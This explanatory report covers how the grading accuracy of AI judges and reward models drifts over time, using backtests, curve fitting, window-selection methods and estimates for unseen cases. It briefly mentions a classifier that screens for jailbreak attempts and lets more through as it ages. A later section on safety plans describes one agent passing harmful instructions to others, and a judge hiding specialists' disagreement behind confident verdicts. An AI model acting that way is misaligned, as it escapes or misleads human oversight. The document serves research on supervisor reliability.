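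With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still helped. The latest score predicted accuracy better than the historical mean but led to worse choices, because some prediction errors are the same for every model. Suppose two judges have averaged 82% and 80% over the past year, and this month's pairs are so hard that both score six points lower. If next month is equally hard, the latest scores of 76% and 74% will be much better predictions than the averages. But they put the judges in the same order, so they do not help the company choose.

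Thomas and colleagues subtracted the average error of all 19 models in each period, leaving only the error that can change the models' ranking. This reduced the latest score's monthly advantage over the historical mean from 19.8% to 3.3%, but its yearly advantage only from 35.1% to 25.5%.

One month's scores are also noisier than a year's. If the two judges are tested on 400 pairs a month and their mistakes are unrelated, the worse judge will score higher in about one month in four. Over twelve months, with 4,800 pairs, it would score higher less than 1% of the time. A company might therefore reasonably use recent scores to estimate how accurate its judge will be next month, and a longer record to choose between two similar judges.

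How quickly old test results become less predictive also depends on the subject. In another experiment, the researchers compared models trained on all available web text with models trained only on the last five years of it. The latest yearly test correctly predicted which would do better the following year in 97% of cases. For general web text, a five-year-old test was right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. For biomedical and scientific papers, the age of the test made little difference.

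Recent examples can also be more useful as training data. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. For the same number of labelled examples, training only on the latest year's examples gave better accuracy in the next year than training on examples spread over all earlier years. The gain averaged 2.6 points and appeared in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples. This suggests that a company with a fixed labelling budget should try spending most of it on recent pairs when it updates a judge, though nobody has repeated the test with a judge.

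### When the test material gets harder or easier

Accuracy can rise or fall on later material, depending on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two tasks. In one, the model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper with the citations removed and identifies which paper belongs in each gap. In the other, it answers questions about news stories without seeing the stories. Both models did worse on later papers and better on later news.

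The models were fixed, so the changes in accuracy must come from the test material. The options in the citation task are all the papers cited in the source paper, so the task would become harder if reference lists grew longer. The news questions cover 2007 to 2020, and the models' training data may include more about the later stories. The researchers tested neither explanation. They also found that two Gemma 3 models were much better at telling true Reddit posts from fake ones when the posts were from 2019 than when they were from 2012, although all the posts were older than the models' cutoff.

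A tester might wrongly conclude from the citation results alone that GPT-5.6 was going out of date, or from the news results alone that it was safe to keep using. Comparing the model with a reference model, like the invented company's second judge, can correct both mistakes. The invented results below are for a judge in its first and third years of use, with a newly trained judge as the reference.

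| What happened to the questions | Old judge, first year | Old judge, third year | New judge, third year | Loss from being out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed equally hard | 84% | 78% | 84% | 6 points |
| Became harder | 84% | 76% | 76% | None |
| Became easier | 84% | 86% | 92% | 6 points |

In the second row, the old judge's accuracy falls by eight points, but a new judge would do no better, so a refresh would waste money. In the third row, the old judge falls six points behind a new one even though its own score rises, so someone who watched only that score would see no reason to replace it.

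Thomas and colleagues did not train reference models for the 12 datasets, so we can't tell how much of the variation across them came from differences in difficulty. The company can use the old judge's score to estimate how many mistakes that judge will make, whatever their cause, and the gap between the old and new judges' scores to estimate how many of those mistakes a refresh would prevent.

### Which architectures lost most

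*Drift Happens* compares how well different kinds of neural network keep their accuracy over time. It uses a rolling backtest on three datasets, in which every trained version was tested on every period, including earlier ones. The results form a grid of training cutoffs against test periods. The diagonal shows each version's score on held-out examples from its last training period.

The first dataset contains 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify each student as male or female. The second contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the task is to predict the number of stars. The third contains abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, each belonging to one or more of seven subjects. For the networks that lost the most and the least in each dataset, the table compares the average on the diagonal with the average on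 all later periods.

| Dataset and measure | Network | Same period | Later periods | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy | Medium convolutional network | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 points |
| Portraits, accuracy | Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
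| Papers, ranking score | ELECTRA, frozen | 91.7% | 84.4% | 7.3 points |
| Papers, ranking score | ModernBERT, frozen | 97.4% | 94.9% | 2.5 points |

Convolutional networks detect small patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, and recurrent networks process text one token at a time. A multilayer perceptron has no such built-in structure. The frozen models had already been trained on large collections of text, and the authors trained only a small final layer. The ranking score is the probability that a network rates a paper on a given subject above a paper that is not on that subject, so random guessing would score 50%.

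The authors conclude that the networks that fit their own period most closely lose accuracy fastest, because they rely on details that later change, such as hairstyles. The results on the portraits and the reviews fit this conclusion, but on the scientific papers most networks started with similar accuracy and lost similar amounts of it. DeBERTa-v3 lost the least on the reviews but was second worst on the papers, so developers can't look up a fixed rate of decline for a type of model.

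Developers should compare judges by their accuracy at the date of use, not by how much accuracy they have lost since training, because a classifier that starts out less accurate has less to lose. One that starts at 69% falls to chance (50%) after losing 19 points, while one that starts at 92% would have to lose 42. The large convolutional network lost 13.7 points on the portraits but was still the most accurate of the 21 networks on later years, at 79.0%.

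However, the ranking of network types can reverse. When trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, recurrent networks had an average error of 1.101 on later reviews, compared with 0.993 for a simpler type that ignores word order. With a 2017 cutoff, the recurrent networks again had the lower error, at 0.794 compared with 0.817. The longer gap between training and test reviews and the smaller amount of training data could both have contributed to the reversal.

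The portraits also provide a real example of rising scores. Of the 21 networks trained up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. The large convolutional network scored 85.9% on portraits from 1978 and an average of 91.4% on later ones. It cannot have learned anything about later fashions, so either the later portraits were easier to classify or the 1978 test portraits were unusually hard. A network of the same type trained up to 2012 scored 98.2% on portraits from 2013. This suggests that the 1978 version was out of date despite its rising score, but the figures cover different years, and the later version was trained on more portraits.

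The losses in the table can't be read as yearly rates, because they average over very different lags, up to a century for the portraits. *Drift Happens* also plots accuracy against lag, and on the portraits every network's accuracy falls close to chance at the longest lags. But only networks with the earliest cutoffs can be tested that far ahead. Those trained up to 1905 scored 40% to 70% even on portraits from that year, and all the scores were multiples of ten, which suggests there were very few test portraits. The results at the longest lags therefore come partly from networks that had learned very little to begin with.

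The time splits for the scientific papers are not clean, because most of the networks received their text through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the others also used pretrained language models. A classifier with a nominal cutoff of 2008 therefore relied on a model trained on much later text. The authors give RoBERTa's earlier exposure to the vocabulary as a reason the losses were small.

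### Dated results for supervisors

All these curves measure models doing a task, and there is no way to convert them into curves for grading accuracy. Grading accuracy could fall more slowly than task accuracy, because a judge that has no information about a recent event may still detect that an answer contradicts itself. It could also fall faster, because it depends on the generators too. Singh and colleagues found that judges did worse on stronger generators' answers even when the questions stayed the same.

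The most direct time-split test of a judge is in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each judge read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and a similar date, and predicted which had more citations. The researchers trained eight judges on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to the end of 2024, then tested them on 1,000 other pairs from the same years and 904 pairs from 2025. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the more-cited paper whichever was shown first.

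| Base model of the judge | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.9% | 66.3% | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.8% | 65.9% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 68.8% | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9% | 72.5% | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5% | 73.9% | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9% | 58.7% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |

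Four judges lost seven or eight points of accuracy, and the other four lost none. With tests of this size, the standard error of each change is about two points, so the falls are very unlikely to be due to chance. The two Qwen3 judges may have kept their accuracy because their base models date from July 2025, and their training data could have included some of that year's papers or discussions of them. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, too early for their training data to include any. Tong and colleagues report that their training still improves the judges on papers published after the base models' release, but this doesn't show that the judges are as accurate on new papers as on old ones.

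The two tests also differ in difficulty. In mathematics and the smaller fields, the papers in a 2025 pair could differ by as few as 12 citations, while those in an older pair had to differ by at least 32. The citation counts for the 2025 papers are from July 2026, when some had been out for only about seven months. The four untrained base models behind the judges that lost accuracy also did worse on the 2025 pairs, but only by two to four points. This suggests that harder pairs explain part of the fall.

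They probably do not explain all of it. In both computer science and physics, the two tests used the same minimum gap of 32 citations. Yet the four judges lost 7 to 12 points in computer science and only 2 or 3 in physics, possibly because computer scientists' interests change faster. Tong and colleagues could have tested this by training a reference judge partly on 2025 papers, but they did not.

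The researchers' collection of papers runs to 7 December 2025, so they probably took the citation counts used to label the training pairs at about that time or later. If so, the judges learned from 2025 citations which subjects of 2024 were becoming popular, and this could have helped them with the 2025 papers. A judge trained only on what people knew at the end of 2024 might have lost more accuracy.

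Tong and colleagues also used the smaller Qwen3 judge as a reward model to train a generator of research ideas. The generator beat its untrained version about as often when it started from papers published after its training period as when it started from earlier ones. But three other language models picked the winners, so this result does not measure the judge's accuracy on the later ideas.

Tracing how accuracy changes over time takes more than two test periods, and no published study seems to have scored a judge or reward model month by month. The nearest equivalent is a study of a classifier that screens users' requests for attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on one month of data from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, while weekly retraining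 kept the share near 0.3%.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech, where the vocabulary changes quickly, and found that results on fixed benchmarks did not match results on tests that take time into account. Both studies make it more plausible that a fixed supervisor can become unreliable within a year. However, they concern classifiers that assess a single piece of text, and a judge that compares two answers to a mathematics problem may decline at a very different rate.

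## How to extrapolate an elapsed-time curve

A company that has scored its judge at several lags can fit a curve to the scores and extend it to a later date. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve, and several shapes usually fit a year of scores about equally well. Published results for judges cover too few dates to show which shape is right.

### Five shapes and what would produce them

In these formulas, $A(h)$ is the judge's accuracy, in per cent, at a lag of $h$ months, and $A_0$ is its accuracy at a lag of zero.

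| Shape | Formula | What would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $A_0$ | Cases and standards stay the same, or their effects cancel out |
| Straight line | $A_0 - bh$ | Each month, the same share of all cases switches to a kind the judge grades less well |
| Decay towards chance | $50 + (A_0 - 50)e^{-\lambda h}$ | Each month, the same fraction of the remaining familiar cases switches to a kind on which the judge can only guess |
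| Decay towards a plateau | $c + (A_0 - c)e^{-\lambda h}$ | The same, except that the judge gets $c$ per cent of the new kind right |
| Sudden step | $A_0$ before month $m$, $A_0 - s$ from then on | One event changes many cases at once, such as a new law or a new generator |

The line and the two decay curves come from one calculation. Suppose that the judge gets $A_0$ per cent of familiar cases right and $c$ per cent of unfamiliar ones, and that a share $f(h)$ of the cases is still familiar after $h$ months. Then

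$$A(h) = f(h)\,A_0 + (1 - f(h))\,c = c + (A_0 - c)\,f(h)$$

If a fixed fraction of the remaining familiar cases disappears each month, $f(h) = e^{-\lambda h}$ and accuracy decays towards $c$. If the same number of familiar cases disappears each month, $f(h)$ and accuracy both fall in a straight line until no familiar cases are left.

A plateau above 50% is plausible because some skills, such as noticing that an answer contradicts itself, do not go out of date. Accuracy can also fall below 50%, which is worse than guessing. For example, after a change in the law, a judge that still applies the old rule will get most of the affected cases wrong.

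### Five scores and three forecasts

Suppose a judge scores 86% at its cutoff and 81% a year later, with three tests in between. The table compares these invented scores with a least-squares line and with two decay curves that pass through the first and last scores.

| Months since cutoff | Measured | Straight line | Decay towards 50% | Decay towards 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
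| 3 | 84.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| 9 | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| 12 | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 24 | – | 75.8% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| 36 | – | 70.8% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| 60 | – | 60.8% | 67.0% | 76.3% |

The curves stay within about 0.35 points of each other during the first year but are more than 15 points apart after five years. By then, the judge on the first curve is not much better than chance, while on the last curve it has lost less than five points since the end of the first year.

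More labels from the first year would hardly help to distinguish the two decay curves. Within that year, the curves differ most at six months, and the company would need roughly 50,000 labelled pairs at that lag for the gap to equal two standard errors. Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. About 2,100 pairs at 24 months, or about 400 at 36 months, would give the same chance of detection. The company would learn much more by testing an older judge of the same kind at a long lag.

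Nor can the company let the data choose the plateau. Three equally spaced scores are enough to calculate one. If accuracy falls by $x$ in the first half of the year and by $y$ in the second, the plateau is

$$c = A_0 - \frac{x^2}{x - y}$$

Extrapolating from the scores at 0, 6 and 12 months gives a plateau of 72.9%. If the six-month score had been 83.0% instead of 83.2%, the plateau would be 77%, and if it had been 83.4%, the plateau would be 52%. With 1,000 pairs, the six-month score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance alone could produce any of these plateaus.

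Sampling error also grows with distance from the data. Even if the decline really is a straight line and the company labels 1,000 pairs at each of the five dates, the 95% confidence interval for the line's value at 36 months would run from about 63% to 78%.

### Months, generator releases or capability

All three curves use calendar months as the unit of time. This suits a judge that loses accuracy because users ask about recent events or because laws change. If accuracy falls mainly because newer generators make subtler mistakes, it may be better to use the number of generator releases or a measure of how much more capable the generators have become. Plotted against months, accuracy would then stay flat between releases and drop at each one.

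One possible measure of capability is Epoch AI's index, which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the two rates as about 8 points a year and about 15.

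Progress was also uneven from year to year. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by almost 16 points by December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The early scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's interval is 115 to 133), but the amount of change in the year after a judge's cutoff could clearly differ a lot from one judge to another.

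The choice of axis can matter more than the choice of curve. Suppose stronger generators caused the whole five-point fall in the invented example, and the best index score rose by 8 points that year. The judge then lost 0.625 points of accuracy per index point. If the index rises by 15 points a year for the next two years, the judge will lose almost 19 more points and be at about 62% after 36 months. This is well below the lowest of the three earlier forecasts, even though it assumes a straight line. A yearly rate of decline measured before 2024 could understate the present rate in the same way.

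The index is also an imperfect axis because it measures how well models do tasks, which may be a poor guide to how hard their answers are to grade. Its scale depends on modelling choices, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not make grading harder by the same amount as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A company whose judge grades essays therefore has little reason to assume that its generators improved at the same rate as the index.

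If the company has kept several old judges, it can check whether time or capability is the better axis. Suppose one judge lost 2 points of accuracy in a year when the capability index rose by 4, and another lost 6 points in a year when it rose by 12. Both lost half a point per index point, although their yearly losses differ by a factor of three. Capability would then be the better axis, at least for these two judges. But to forecast accuracy at a given date, the company would also have to forecast capability. Epoch AI compared eight growth curves and found that several predicted later progress well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

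### What a limit on monthly change guarantees

Instead of choosing a shape, the company could assume a limit on how fast its cases change. A common measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P') = \sup_B |P(B) - P'(B)|$$

Let $P_t$ be the joint distribution of questions, answers and correct verdicts in month $t$, and suppose that the distance between one month and the next is never more than $d$. For a fixed judge, "the verdict is correct" is the same event every month, and its probability is the judge's accuracy. That probability can change by at most $d$ in a month, so over $h$ months

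$$|A(t+h) - A(t)| \le hd$$

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) adds up monthly changes in the same way to bound how far old data can differ from current data. The distribution has to include the correct verdicts, because these can change too. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) traces this general version to earlier work by Bartlett.

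Even a small $d$ gives only a weak guarantee. If $d$ is one percentage point per month, a judge that starts at 86% accuracy could fall to 62% after two years and to 50%, which is no better than guessing, after three. Accuracy would fall this fast if, each month, one case in a hundred changed from a kind the judge gets right to a kind it gets wrong.

Most real changes would reduce accuracy by less. If all the users of a legal service switched from asking about inheritance to asking about tax, the total variation distance would be close to its maximum of 100 points, but the judge might be just as accurate on the new questions. Mohri and Muñoz Medina criticise an equivalent measure for this reason, and because nobody can estimate it accurately and efficiently from a limited sample. They replace it with the largest change in expected error across the models under consideration, which for a single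 fixed judge is the change in its own accuracy. The bound is then tighter but almost uninformative, since it reduces to the fact that the total fall over $h$ months is at most $h$ times the largest monthly fall.

With either measure, the company needs to know $d$ for future months, and it cannot learn this from past data. The invented judge lost 1.5 points in its first three months, so its cases must have moved by at least half a point in at least one of them. They may have moved much further in ways that did not affect its accuracy. Even a perfect record of past changes would not show whether next month will be like the last twelve or a new generator will change a fifth of the cases, because the company's data up to today would be the same either way. Mazzetto and Upfal call the assumption of a known limit unrealistic and say that algorithms that depend on it are not usable in practice.

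The company controls some causes of change, but not what users ask. If it postpones a new generator or keeps its annotation guide fixed for six months, it has a reason to expect less change during that period.

### How much old data to use

A forecast starts from an estimate of the judge's present accuracy, and the company has to decide how many months of results to average for that estimate (the window). A short window contains few pairs, so its average is noisy. A long window includes results from when the judge was more accurate, so its average tends to be too high. The table shows the typical error for a hypothetical judge that is right about 80% of the time, if the company labels 100 pairs a month.

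| Months averaged | Sampling error alone | Total error if accuracy falls 0.5 points a month | Total error if accuracy falls 0.05 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 12 | 1.2 points | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 24 | 0.8 points | 5.8 points | 1.0 points |

With the faster decline, averaging about five months is best, and a two-year average is worse than a single month. With the slower decline, the two-year average is the best of the four. The company does not know the rate of decline in advance, so it cannot use such a table to choose the right window.

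Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a method that chooses the window from the data. For each window of the last $k$ periods, it calculates the average $\hat\mu_k$ and a margin of error $\hat\psi_k$. It then compares the window with every shorter one and counts any disagreement beyond their combined margins as evidence that the longer window is out of date:

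$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \le k}\big(|\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\big)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The method picks the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$.

Suppose that a judge averages 79% over the last three months, with a margin of three points, and 86% over the last 24 months, with a margin of one point. The averages differ by seven points and the margins add up to four, so the 24-month window gets a penalty of three points. Adding its margin of one point gives a total of four. If the three-month window agrees with the shorter ones, it gets no penalty and its total is its margin of three points. The method selects the window with the lower total, which is then the three-month one.

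Han and colleagues prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the method does about as well as choosing the window that best balances bias and sampling error. If nothing has changed since a sudden step, it does about as well as someone who knew the step's date and used only the data since then. Under gradual drift with one observation per period, the best window grows in proportion to $d^{-2/3}$ as the drift slows. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error is about half as large.

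The researchers also tested the method on real data, using it to choose among prediction models. One task was to estimate the share of new machine-learning papers that were about deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The best fixed window was 64 weeks. The method's error was about 40% higher than that window's, but little more than a third of the error with a one-week window. The other task was to predict apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. The best fixed window was four months, and the method's error was only about 3% higher. The method did not match the best window in either task, but it avoided the worst ones without any information about how fast the data was changing.

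Other methods use similar comparisons. Mazzetto and Upfal start with the latest observation and keep doubling the sample until the larger sample disagrees too much with the smaller one. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) treats the choice between recent and pooled data as a test for harmful change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) repeatedly resamples the data to set the allowed disagreement, then keeps the longest window that passes. Its method had lower total forecast losses than fixed windows or the full history in simulations and on financial data.

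A company can choose between two judges by applying the same method to the difference between their scores. Han and colleagues do this, and use a knockout tournament when there are more than two candidates. The best window for the difference may be longer than for either judge's own accuracy, because a month of hard cases lowers both scores and so may change the difference less. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) also selects which past data to use when comparing models, including models trained on different lengths of history.

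Han and colleagues' method uses windows to estimate accuracy in the current period, not to forecast future accuracy. The researchers assume nothing about trends and leave using them to future work. When accuracy declines steadily, any average over several periods is higher than the latest score. The mean of the five invented scores, for example, is 83.3%, more than two points above the latest one. The company can use these methods to estimate the judge's current accuracy, but it still needs a rule for extending the curve.

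### Testing the rule on earlier judges

The company can backtest the extrapolation rule just as it backtests the judge. It picks a past date, fits the curve only to the scores available by then, and compares the forecast with the later scores. It then repeats this for other dates. A grid of results like the one in *Drift Happens* is suitable because each row contains the elapsed-time curve for one training cutoff, and the company can hide the later test periods to recreate what it would have known on the past date.

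Epoch AI tested its eight growth curves by fitting each one to an initial set of models, predicting the capability of all later models, then adding one model to the set and repeating the process. It measured errors up to 12 months ahead and chose six months as the main horizon beforehand, so it could not pick a horizon that favoured a particular curve. It also checked whether leaving out a small part of the data would change which curve won, and kept any curve that won at least 5% of these checks. A company could use this procedure to decide which curves to keep in its forecast.

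The study also shows how hindsight can enter such a test. On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long chains of reasoning before answering) and one for all others. But the first test on the capability index used data up to June 2024, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came out that September. A forecaster in June would have had no reason to include a second line and no data to fit it. A fair backtest of a rule should include only shapes that someone would have considered at the time.

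Thomas and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence about extending trends in accuracy. Besides the methods covered in the previous section, they tested a straight line, damped Holt (a trend that flattens out over time) and exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent scores and extends no trend). The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, when predicting one period ahead.

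| Rule | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Flattening trend | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Latest score (no change) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |

For yearly scores, extending a line gave errors more than a third larger than assuming no change from the latest score. For monthly scores on the 12 datasets, extending a line was more accurate than assuming no change, but exponential smoothing was more accurate still. The line's advantage over assuming no change therefore probably came from averaging out noise rather than from its slope.

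These results are a reason to distrust a fitted slope, but they do not show that a judge's accuracy will stay the same. Many of the test cases predate the models' training cutoffs, so the scores may contain little of the steady decline that a line could capture. The forecasts also extend only one year or one month ahead, and a line that is slightly wrong after one year could be badly wrong after three.

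Extrapolating the model itself has not worked reliably either. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested methods that use past versions of a model's parameters to construct a version for future data, on tasks ranging from summarising news to classifying land use in satellite images. None consistently beat using the latest version.

### Reporting a range and a horizon

A company with several old judges can estimate how large its forecasting errors are at each horizon. Suppose it has judges with cutoffs at the end of every year from 2020 to 2025 and has scored them all through the end of 2026. It fits a curve to each judge's first year of scores and checks the forecast against that judge's later scores. Five judges have enough scores to test a forecast 12 months past the first year, four have enough to test one 24 months past it, and only one has enough to test a forecast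 60 months past it.

Suppose the four forecasts at 24 months were off by 2, 3, 5 and 9 points. If the next error is exchangeable with these, it has a one in five chance of being the largest of the five. A range of nine points either way would therefore cover the true accuracy about 80% of the time. To reach 95%, the company would need 19 earlier forecasts. The four forecasts also provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because they overlap in time and a single release in 2024 could have affected several of them.

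The company with only one judge and five scores can do a smaller test. It fits the line to the scores at 0, 3 and 6 months and the decay curves to the scores at 0 and 6 months, then uses each to predict the score at 12 months. The line gives 80.4%, decay towards 50% gives 80.6% and decay towards 76% gives 81.2%. All are within about 0.6 points of the actual 81.0%, while assuming no change since month six would have been 2.2 points too high. The standard error is about 1.2 points on 1,000 pairs, so the test cannot rank the three curves, but it gives some support for extending any of them by six months.

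Six months past the last score, the three curves give 78.3%, 78.8% and 79.5%, so the choice of shape makes little difference. The range is 70.8% to 77.3% at 36 months and 60.8% to 76.3% at 60 months, but the company has not tested its curves that far ahead. It should report the 18-month range, widened for sampling error and for the errors of earlier forecasts, and leave out the 36- and 60-month ranges. If it quotes a figure for 36 months, it should include the 62% from the capability axis, since the five scores don't rule that out.

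A range across smooth curves also leaves out sudden steps. The first year contains no step, so curves fitted to it cannot predict when one will come or how large it will be. If the company knows it will adopt a new generator in month 15, it should end the forecast there and label a sample of the new generator's answers before making another forecast.

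## What makes a situation unprecedented, and whether past surprises can stand in for it

A company can label a sample of a new generator's answers because the answers exist and people can tell good ones from bad. It cannot label cases that do not exist yet, or cases where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

### Four ways for a case to be new

Suppose a company uses a judge to compare safety plans, in which developers explain how an AI system could cause harm and how they will prevent it. The judge learned from plans for chatbots and coding assistants that each worked alone for one user. After its cutoff, developers start building systems in which thousands of agents divide up work and message each other. The judge might then have to compare any of these pairs of plans.

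| How the case is new | The two plans | What a backtest can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Merely later | For a chatbot like the earlier ones, written six months after the cutoff | Accuracy, from a fair sample of later plans |
| New instance of a known kind | For the first chatbot that gives tax advice, with familiar risks | Accuracy, if the test includes other new instances |
| New kind | For a system of many agents, where specialists agree on the better plan | Nothing, unless the test period includes such plans |
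| Unsettled standard | For the same system, where specialists disagree on the better plan | Nothing, because there is no correct verdict to compare with |

The agents create risks that the earlier plans did not cover. One agent can pass a harmful instruction to the others, and shutting it down leaves the rest running. If one of two plans addresses these risks and the other ignores them, specialists will probably agree on the better plan, even though the judge has never seen the problem. But if one plan restricts the agents heavily and keeps few records, while the other gives them more freedom and records everything, specialists may reasonably disagree about which is better until people have experience with such systems.

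Whether a case is a new instance of a familiar kind or a new kind depends on what the judge needs to know. If the main risk of the tax chatbot turns out to be one that no earlier plan mentioned, the case is a new kind. The judge can still get a new kind of case right. For example, if one of the plans for the agents contradicts itself, the judge may choose the other without understanding much about agents.

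A company can test whether a standard is settled by asking several specialists to label the same pairs independently. Two people who choose at random agree half the time, so 55% agreement would suggest almost no shared standard, while 95% would suggest a clear one. The company could also let the judge answer "cannot tell" and check whether it does so on the pairs the specialists disagree about. If the judge gives a confident verdict on every such pair, people won't learn of a disagreement they should know about.

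### No errors in n cases

Suppose the judge has never made a certain serious error, such as approving a plan with no way to shut the system down. If its true rate of this error is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when $n$ is above 30.

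With 300 plans and no serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 plans without a serious error. If only ten of the 300 plans concerned systems of many agents, the exact bound for those systems is 26%. If none did, $(1-p)^0$ is 1 for every value of $p$, so the test cannot rule out any error rate for them.

The cases must also be independent. Plans that share a template are not independent, and neither are pairs that share a question. If the 300 plans came from 30 templates, and the judge treated all plans from one template alike, the bound would be close to 10%. Even with independent cases, the bound applies only to future cases from the same distribution as the test.

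### The chance of an unseen kind

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind absent from the sample. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* traces it to Good and Turing's work on breaking the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among $n$ cases, the estimate is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

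If a company sorts 2,000 cases by kind and finds 40 kinds with only one case each, the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is 2%. This is because, if the company removed each case in turn and checked the other 1,999 for one of the same kind, it would find none for 40 of the 2,000 cases.

The company can combine this with the 3/n rule to plan roughly for the worst case. If the judge's error rate is 1% on familiar kinds and 100% on unseen ones, its overall rate is $0.98 \times 1\% + 2\%$, or about 3%. This is not a 95% bound, because the 2% is an estimate.

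In small samples, the estimate can change a lot by chance. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 20%. One more meaning that occurred once would have raised it to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. The paper's proposed correction, which moves unreliable estimates towards 50%, gives 20.4% here, slightly closer to the assumed true value of 21%. With 2,000 cases, one more kind that occurred once would change the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points.

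The estimate covers all unseen kinds together, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, and gives no probability for any one of them. The 2% could consist of 20 kinds that each account for one case in 1,000. In the next 10,000 cases, each would appear about ten times, and the company could start collecting labels for it. Or the 2% could consist of 2,000 kinds that each account for one case in 100,000, and most of these would not appear in the next 10,000 cases.

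A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, forecasts how many new kinds will turn up in a further sample $t$ times as large as the first:

$$\hat{U} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1}\, t^k\, \Phi_k$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is the number of kinds that occur $k$ times. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the estimator works well for $t$ up to 1 but can become unstable above that. At $t=1$, each kind already seen adds one to the estimate or subtracts one from it. At $t=2$, a kind with ten cases subtracts 1,024, and a kind with eleven adds 2,048. A company with 2,000 cases can therefore use the estimator for the next 2,000, but not for the next 4,000.

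These figures depend on how the company defines a kind. If it sorts its 2,000 cases into 12 broad subjects, every subject will probably occur more than once, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every case as its own kind, the estimate will be 100%. Each kind needs to be narrow enough that skill on one case is good evidence of skill on the others.

According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method for estimating the chance of an unseen kind is guaranteed to reduce its relative error as the sample grows, unless one makes assumptions about the distribution.

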